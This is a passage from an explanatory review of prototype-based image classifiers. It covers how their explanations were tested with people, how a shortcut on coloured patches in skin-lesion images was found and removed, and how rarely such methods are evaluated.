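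Ma and colleagues remove any ball that contains no training patches, because there is nothing to show people. In one network based on ProtoPool, a starting radius of 4.0 left only about 61 of 202 prototypes, and accuracy on CUB fell from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, about 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%. Larger balls keep more prototypes, but the patches in each ball may have less in common.

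To fill the balls, they changed ProtoPNet's cluster term so that it pulls the closest $k$ prototypes of the correct species toward each photograph instead of only one. In their version of ProtoPNet, $k$ is 10, which is also the number of prototypes per species, so training pulls every prototype toward some patch of every photograph of its species. If a wing is hidden in a photograph, the wing prototype is pulled toward a patch showing something else. This may make some concepts broader than their examples suggest.

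On CUB, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.2, depending on the classifier and backbone. The extra examples can correct a false impression of what a prototype represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows a single patch with a red throat, which a birdwatcher would assume is the reason for the classification. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for a comparable prototype, some with red throats and some with gray ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that this prototype covers the gray head and the transition to the body. But it comes from a different trained network, so it doesn't prove that the ProtoPNet prototype represents the same features.

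### Can people use the explanations?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the additional patches help people. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly selected ten test photographs. For each photograph, participants saw explanations for the two species to which the network gave the highest probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, and had to choose the species the network had predicted. One survey used explanations from ProtoPNet and the other used those from ProtoConcepts.

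| Explanations from | Correct choices | Compared with guessing (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | no significant difference (p = 0.29) |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% | significantly better (p = 0.00003) |

People shown ProtoPNet's explanations did no better than chance (50%), even though the pictures came from prototypes that had contributed to the decision. People shown ProtoConcepts' explanations got about one more answer in ten right. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

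These tests show that the gap is unlikely to come from chance differences between participants, but not that it would be as large with other photographs, because everyone answered about the same small set. Participants may also have used the extra patches to judge which species looked more like the bird, since several patches give a better picture of a species than one does. Whenever the network was right, this would give the correct answer without any understanding of the network's reasons.

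The study adapted a task from *HIVE*, a 2022 framework by Kim, Meister and colleagues for testing visual explanations with people. Kim and colleagues found that explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions and did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from wrong ones. An explanation made of plausible matches can have this effect because the runner-up species often has plausible matches too.

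HIVE also compared people's judgments of similarity with the network's and, according to Elhadri and colleagues, found a clear gap. In one example, ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. On ProtoTree's scale, these scores correspond to distances of only 0.04 and 0.007, so the network treated the patches as nearly identical. A better display can make such a mismatch easier to notice but can't fix it.

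Experts sometimes judge the pictures more favorably. Carloni trained ProtoPNet to classify masses in mammograms and asked a radiologist whether the prototypes were good, whether the highlighted matches made clinical sense, and whether the explanations as a whole were relevant. He concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's view. But Elhadri and colleagues, looking at other medical applications, report many irrelevant prototypes and highlighted areas that don't line up with the relevant tissue.

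An expert's approval shows only that a picture is plausible. A radiologist can confirm that the edge of a mass is worth examining, but she cannot tell from the picture whether the network used the edge or a faint trace of how the image was stored. To test whether the picture is faithful, researchers have to alter the image and see how the score changes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

### Finding and removing a misleading part

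Readable parts are most useful when they show that a network relies on something that obviously should not matter. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training data, colored patches appeared only in images of benign lesions. One of the network's parts detected these patches, and the network counted them as evidence for "benign". Pictures of the part immediately revealed the error, but testing on images from the same source would not have exposed it, because the shortcut works there too.

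In a weighted sum, a person can remove such a part by setting its weight to 0. Invented numbers for a malignant lesion next to a colored patch show the effect:

| Part | Detection score | Weight | Points for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored patch | 1.0 | 12 | benign, 12 |
| Even pigment | 0.3 | 10 | benign, 3 |
| Irregular border | 0.8 | 10 | malignant, 8 |

With the colored patch, the network predicts "benign" because that class scores 15 and "malignant" scores 8. Removing the patch lowers the "benign" score to 3, so the prediction changes to "malignant". In classification-by-components, the weights of each class add up to 1, so someone removing the patch would also have to scale up the remaining weights to keep the classes comparable.

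Deleting the part from the sum may not remove its information from the network. The receptive field of the cell that detects the border may include the colored patch beside it, and training may have let the patch influence the border's score too. Retraining may also teach the network a new part for the same shortcut.

ProtoPDebug, a method that Elhadri and colleagues describe, addresses the second risk. People inspect the prototypes and mark the misleading ones, and the network is then trained further with a penalty for relearning them. This is meant to improve results on images where the shortcut no longer works, such as malignant lesions with colored patches, so measuring the improvement requires test images of that kind. On ordinary test images, accuracy may fall after a successful correction, because the network has lost a cue that works there.

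Elhadri and colleagues warn that people may also make the network less accurate, either by rejecting a useful feature because it doesn't match their intuition or by deliberately giving harmful feedback. The method also depends on clear prototypes, because if one responds to both colored patches and reddish skin, neither keeping nor deleting it is right.

### What researchers seldom measure

Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers and counted 45 that introduce or apply methods and only three analyses. They found no agreement on how to judge the explanations. Tests with experts on real tasks would be the most informative, but researchers rarely run them because they take so much time and money. Automatic measures such as consistency and spatial misalignment take much less of both, but Elhadri and colleagues caution that these do not carry over well to harder cases, such as comparing the prototypes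 of two different models or explaining several networks combined.

They also report that training the same classifier again can produce different prototypes. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy may therefore give different reasons for the same decision. A user study that uses pictures from a single trained network can't show whether pictures from another training run would have helped people as much.

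Researchers usually don't know in advance which parts of a natural photograph a network should use, and they can't remove a beak from a photographed bird without leaving traces. Partly for these reasons, Elhadri and colleagues recommend synthetic collections such as FunnyBirds. When a computer draws the birds, researchers can change one part without altering the pixels that don't depend on it. They could then check whether a part's score reacts to that part alone. They could also test negative evidence in classification-by-components directly, by removing the cardinal's beak from an otherwise unchanged picture and checking whether the flycatcher's score rises by the amount its weights predict.
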